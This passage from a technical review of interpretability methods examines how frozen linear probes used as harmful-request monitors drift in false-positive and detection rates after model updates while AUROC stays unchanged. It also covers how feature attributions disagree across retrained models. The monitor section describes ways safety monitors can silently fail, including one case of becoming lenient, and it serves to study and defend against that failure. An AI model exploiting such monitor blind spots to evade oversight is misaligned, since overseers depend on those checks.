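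When the weights change, a study's conclusions can also depend on whether the probe is refitted or kept frozen. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether character training made a model represent false beliefs from the character's era as more true. They scaled the probe scores so that a typical false statement scored 0 and a typical true one scored 1, then compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods the character would have rejected. After the more thorough training, the believed falsehoods gained 0.20 more than the rejected ones with refitted probes, but only 0.04 more with the frozen probe.

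A third calculation kept the frozen probe's direction but reset the 0 and 1 points of its scale using the trained model's scores. The difference was 0.39, so most of what the frozen probe had missed was still visible along its old direction, but the old scale no longer fit.

### Same ranking, different error rates

A monitor's threshold relies on that scale. Suppose an update adds the same vector δ to every activation. The frozen probe's score becomes

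w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

so every score changes by the same amount, w·δ. The order of the examples stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the threshold is now in the wrong place.

Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 3 apart. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests is 2.33 above the harmless average. If all scores rise by 1.3 and the threshold stays fixed, it is only 1.03 above the new harmless average, and the monitor flags 15% of harmless requests.

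| Change in every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| up by 1.3 standard deviations | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| down by 1.3 standard deviations | 0.01% | 27% | 0.98 |

In the second row, the developers would quickly notice the false alarms. In the third, the monitor would raise unusually few alarms while missing most harmful requests. Psychologists would say that the intercept had changed but the loading had not, so the scores fail strong measurement invariance.

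### Thresholds after public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often this happens across 16 updates to public models. They fitted a probe for harmful prompts on the earlier model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the later model. They ran 18 tests in total, using two datasets of prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the probes had gone stale.

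| Update | False-positive rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% / 79.1% | 0.917 / 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% / 89.8% | 0.973 / 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% / 57.0% | 0.916 / 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last stage of training | 1.1 | 83.1% / 83.5% | 0.986 / 0.986 |
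| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% / 36.5% | 0.978 / 0.973 |

The top row shows the largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, which is nearly the same as the change in the worked example. The ratio in the table is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01. On safe prompts that sound unsafe, the same update raised the share flagged at another layer from 5.3% to 48.0%. The monitor became too lenient only in the bottom row's test, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

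The first nine tests all began with a base model, and the rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate doubled in two of them. Shire and Kim don't attribute this difference to the kind of update, because the two groups also differed in prompt format.

Updates often change the spread of a probe's scores as well as their average, so a uniform shift explains only part of the change in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim adjusted the benign prompts' old scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones. This reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests from the second group, which covered several layers. Adjusting the mean alone did so in 73.0%. In the 22 tests where the rate had changed by more than that factor, the full adjustment worked in 17 and the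 mean alone in 9. The adjustment uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain the change but can't forecast it.

A shift in activations can change a probe's scores even if it is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction. When Shire and Kim trained adapters on a dataset about safe responses, the shift in the average benign activation had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.05 with the probe's direction. But the shift was large enough that even its small component along the probe changed the scores. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times for a general instruction dataset. Each figure comes from a single training run.

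These adapters lowered AUROC by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference because the studies used different models, data and amounts of training. They also averaged activations over tokens and chose the best layer, whereas Duan read the last token at six fixed layers. In Shire and Kim's tests, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers, so the choice of layer may account for some of the difference.

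Realignment did not reliably fix thresholds. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 tests, the 18 above and nine with adapters they trained themselves. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a flexible linear map, and in 13 with a rotation. AUROC stayed high throughout, so Duan's finding that realignment repaired every case applies to rankings, not to error rates at a fixed threshold.

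Shire and Kim got better results with a simpler repair. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold so that the monitor again flagged 1% of them. On other benign prompts from the same source, the false-positive rate then averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times the target in the first nine tests. This repair needs no new labels, but it can't guarantee the old detection rate. After the Mistral update in the top row of the table, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

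## Whether feature attributions agree across retrained models

Feature attribution scores how much each input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, contributed to a model's output. A probe instead shows what someone can read from the model's activations. Retrained models all take the same inputs, so researchers can compare their attributions without an alignment map. But models whose outputs agree on all the available data can still depend on different inputs.

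### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂).

A network's gradient can be zero for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although the output is higher than at x = 0.

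Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′.

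Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a model, the calculation works as follows:

1. Start with every input missing.
2. Add the inputs one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step.
3. Average each input's change over all possible orders.

A model can't run with inputs missing, so researchers have to fill them in. The baseline version uses fixed values. The marginal version draws values from the data regardless of the inputs already added, while the conditional version draws only values compatible with those inputs.

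Attribution methods can disagree about a single model. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Baseline Shapley values give (½, ½), because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other. Axioms have not settled the choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique, and prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms. Comparisons between training runs therefore need to use the same method and baseline.

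### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose two inputs are equal in every example, such as a length measured in metres and the same length measured in feet, then converted to metres. Three models then make identical predictions on the data.

| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | Attribution | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | (½, ½) | ½ |

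Gradients, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values all give these attributions for the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), and the attributions describe each model correctly. Retrained models can therefore make the same predictions but have different attributions, even with a perfect attribution method. The last column shows that the models' outputs would differ if x₁ and x₂ had different values. No test on the original data can reveal this difference between the models. A linear probe can't either, because a probe for x₁ would work perfectly on the activations of a model that uses only x₂.

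Conditional Shapley values, by contrast, give the two inputs equal shares of the credit in all three models. Once x₁ is known, so is x₂, so whichever input comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders splits it equally. These values always agree for models that make the same predictions on the data, but they also give x₂ half the credit in a model that doesn't use it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. Conditional Shapley values gave the other seven nonzero scores.

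Conditional Shapley values thus resemble probes, because they reflect which inputs carry information about the output, including inputs the model doesn't use. The shares also depend on how many copies of an input the table contains, since a third identical column would reduce each share from ½ to ⅓. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that it isn't obvious whether related inputs should count as separate players.

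The marginal version gives no credit to unused inputs, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0). *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing Shapley values, warns that a model's output on such inputs has little practical relevance. That is a good objection if the aim is to explain predictions on ordinary data, but a claim about mechanism has to consider these inputs because they are the only ones that distinguish the three models.

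### How often retraining reverses a ranking

Real inputs are rarely identical, but many are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
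- **Complete:** it has no ties.

To prove this, suppose one training run scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

The theorem assumes that such reversals occur, so its practical importance depends on how common they are. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models, which combine many small decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than 10% of the models. Datasets with more inputs are more likely to meet this criterion, because one unstable pair is enough. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest.

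Correlation alone doesn't make two features swap places in importance when a model is retrained. In data from the lender Lending Club, a person's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order always remained stable because age contributed about three times as much. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour cell size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and they swapped places in 48% of models.

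On the same data, 87% of pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for trees. Some of the networks' instability could have come from noise in the attribution method, which estimated Shapley values by sampling. Caraker and colleagues therefore repeated the attribution 20 times on one fixed network. Only 11% of pairs were then unstable, or 4% with larger samples, so most of the instability came from retraining.

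A seed test can also make rankings look more stable than they are. When the tree models used every row and column of the data, training was deterministic, so 50 different seeds produced identical rankings. The reversals reappeared when the models were trained on different random subsets of the rows.

Averaging the attributions of many retrained models makes the feature ranking much more stable. Caraker and colleagues recommend this, and in one credit dataset it cut the reversal rate for a pair of features from 40% to zero. But in the equal-inputs example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (½, ½), which is wrong for both models. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, so someone investigating a particular deployed model still needs that model's own attributions.

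### Importance across all good models

Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They measure how much a model f relies on an input by scrambling that input across examples:

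MR(f) = loss with the input scrambled / ordinary loss

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the Rashomon set.

Suppose the outcome is x plus random noise, each with variance 1, and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always equal x. Every model wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ has a squared-error loss of 1. Scrambling x₁ raises the loss to 1 + 2w².

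| w | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on both, scrambled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If neither weight can be negative, model class reliance for each input runs from 1 (no reliance) to 3. A good model can therefore ignore either input but not both, and reliance on the pair is always 3. Fisher and colleagues' definition allows for such groups of inputs. Reliance on a group can be stable across good models even when reliance on its members is not, just as unstable autoencoder features can span a stable subspace.

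The range of an input's importance across good models can itself be unstable. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from one dataset of 124 examples. The Rashomon set, which contains the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, varied from ten models to over ten thousand across the samples. On a measure where 0 means no importance, the range for one input was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, which suggests that good models can ignore it, and 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that none can.

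Their alternative combines the samples:

1. Draw many bootstrap samples.
2. Find every good model for each sample.
3. Calculate the share of those models in which the input's importance is at most k.
4. Average this share over the samples, and repeat for every value of k.

For example, if 10 of 100 good models ignore an input in one sample and 4,000 of 5,000 ignore it in another, the average of the two shares is 45%. Pooling the models would give 79%, because the larger sample would have 50 times the weight.

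Donnelly and colleagues used this method to look for genes that help predict HIV activity in infected cells. For LINC00486, a gene that no one had linked to HIV, the probability that its importance was above zero was 78.4%, but the model class reliance range included zero in 96.2% of the samples. The two results are compatible because the range extends to zero if even one good model ignores the gene.

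A modest number of models may be enough to rank features usefully by importance. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from smaller sets of trees with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees. On one banking dataset, the rank correlation with the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100 trees.

These methods need the whole Rashomon set, which researchers can compute only for simple classes such as sparse decision trees and linear models. For neural networks, researchers retrain the network many times and treat the resulting models as a sample of the set. The sample contains only models that the training procedure tends to reach, so it can miss good models that rely on other inputs.

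### Which source of randomness matters most

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training: the initial weights, the order of the data, and which units dropout switches off. For each dataset and batch size, they trained 100 networks for each source, varying only that source, and another 100 varying all three. They used small fully connected networks for three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, for two image datasets. With four batch sizes, they trained 8,000 networks in total.

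They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best network's, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For each input, they compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class and measured what fraction of the most relevant features the two attributions shared, repeating this for four attribution methods. The table shows the spread of accuracy at a batch size of 32 for ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, along with the general pattern for attributions.

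| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy, ISOLET | Standard deviation of accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attribution overlap on tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1.6 points | 0.3 points | lower |
| Data order | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | higher |
| Dropout | 0.9 points | 0.3 points | higher |
| All three | 1.5 points | 0.4 points | lower |

On tabular data, varying the initial weights changed feature attributions most, and varying everything at once had a similar effect. The differences were much smaller on images. Varying the initial weights usually produced the fewest near-optimal tabular networks, yet their attributions differed most, so having more near-optimal models did not mean having more varied explanations.

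Apicella and colleagues suggest that the images' larger number of features may make accidental overlap more likely. This can't explain a higher average overlap, because two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, however many features there are. The type of network might explain it, but the experiment can't test this because it used no dataset with both types. The results for data order and dropout come from a single set of initial weights per dataset, so different initial weights might change them.

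### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuned language models usually start from the same pretrained weights, which removes most of the variation in initial weights, but their attributions can still disagree. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a small text classifier for each task, using either RoBERTa or its French counterpart CamemBERT. The seed controlled the data order, dropout and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

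They selected copies with equivalent accuracy and texts that every copy classified the same way. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute each prediction to words. This method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. To measure stability, they correlated each copy's attributions with the average attributions of the other copies.

In the first task, one class of sentences contained "John" and the other "James". The attributions were almost perfectly stable and concentrated on the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered stability slightly. Stability fell more when a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. An attribution can't highlight a missing word, and the correlation for this class fell to about 0.7.

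If every pair of models has a correlation of r, each model's correlation with the average of many others is about √r. A correlation of 0.7 with the average therefore implies that two individual models correlate at only about 0.5.

The largest differences were between two real tasks, telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and telling news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, while the articles require more attention to how words relate. The tasks also differed in language and text length, so vocabulary may not be the only cause.

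Caraker and colleagues ran a smaller test on DistilBERT, fine-tuning it with five seeds. In 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad", the word that received more attention changed between seeds. When they instead added random noise to the attention weights, the order changed in 88% of pairs. Fine-tuning moves the weights much less than this noise did, so the 88% figure is weak evidence about ordinary retraining. Attention is also a poor proxy for attribution, because a word can receive attention without affecting the output.

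Low agreement also occurs outside text. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that separately trained speech classifiers made the same predictions on the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed poorly.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

High agreement between seeds is not enough to validate an attribution, because a method that ignores the model would give identical results for every seed. An edge detector, for instance, produces the same outline of a bird whichever network classifies the picture.

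In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on a trained network's weights by replacing those weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This is similar to testing a probe on an untrained network. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly did. The researchers also retrained networks on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed.

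Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input. People who judge maps by eye could therefore mistake a random network's map for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of these checks depend on the data. Guided backpropagation, which had originally failed, passed on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The original failure may therefore be partly due to images in which one object dominates whatever the weights are. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a map could do that without identifying the right inputs.

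Comparing several attribution methods on the same retrained models helps separate the method's influence from the model's. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared which words and positions each method tended to score highly across ten fine-tuned models. The methods still differed in the combined results from all ten seeds, so at least some of these biases came from the methods.

Agreement between methods should also be compared with chance. In the breast cancer data, 97% of the pairs that were unstable under Shapley values were also unstable under permutation importance, which scrambles one input at a time. But 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 91%.

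### Attribution along a probe's direction

Concept activation vectors bring probes and attribution together. Been Kim and colleagues introduced them in 2018 to measure how much a classifier's output depends on a concept that people can name. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", for example, researchers take these steps:

1. Fit a linear probe at one layer to separate pictures of stripes from random pictures.
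2. Take the probe's weights v as the concept's direction.
3. For each picture of a zebra, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation, and take its dot product with v.
4. Report the share of pictures for which this product is positive.

The product shows whether a tiny step along v would raise the zebra score, so it bears on whether the model uses the concept as well as whether the concept can be decoded. But the final score counts only the signs of these products, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly on every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

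Many directions would give a high or low score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the probe with different sets of random pictures and compare the scores with those of probes fitted to separate one random set from another. They reject the concept if the two groups of scores don't differ significantly.

This test can't distinguish a concept from its correlates. If the striped pictures also tend to show grass, every refitted probe may respond to grass rather than stripes, and its scores may still differ reliably from those of random directions.

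The method can also get the sign of a concept's effect wrong, because a probe's weights can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the earlier example, the activation entries were h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, where c is the concept and n is noise, and the best probe was (1, −1). Suppose the class score is h₁ + 2h₂, which equals c + 3n, so raising the concept raises the class score. The gradient is (1, 2), and its product with the probe's weights is 1 − 2 = −1 for every input, so the concept gets a score of 0, as if it counted against the class. Replacing the probe's weights with the pattern (1, 0), the direction in which the concept moves the activations, gives a product of 1 and a score of 1. Comparison with random concepts wouldn't expose the mistake, because every refitted probe would point in about the same wrong direction.

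There is little evidence on retraining. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with different seeds and fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and transitions from fine to coarse texture. Probes at the same layer typically reached similar accuracy. Accuracy also held up after they removed the 10,000 training images that had contributed most to a concept and retrained the classifiers. They take this as evidence that networks learn concepts robustly. However, the texture test used only 20 validation images, so one error changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. They also fitted new probes to each network and compared the probes' accuracy, which doesn't show whether the classifiers' outputs depended on either concept to the same degree in each run.
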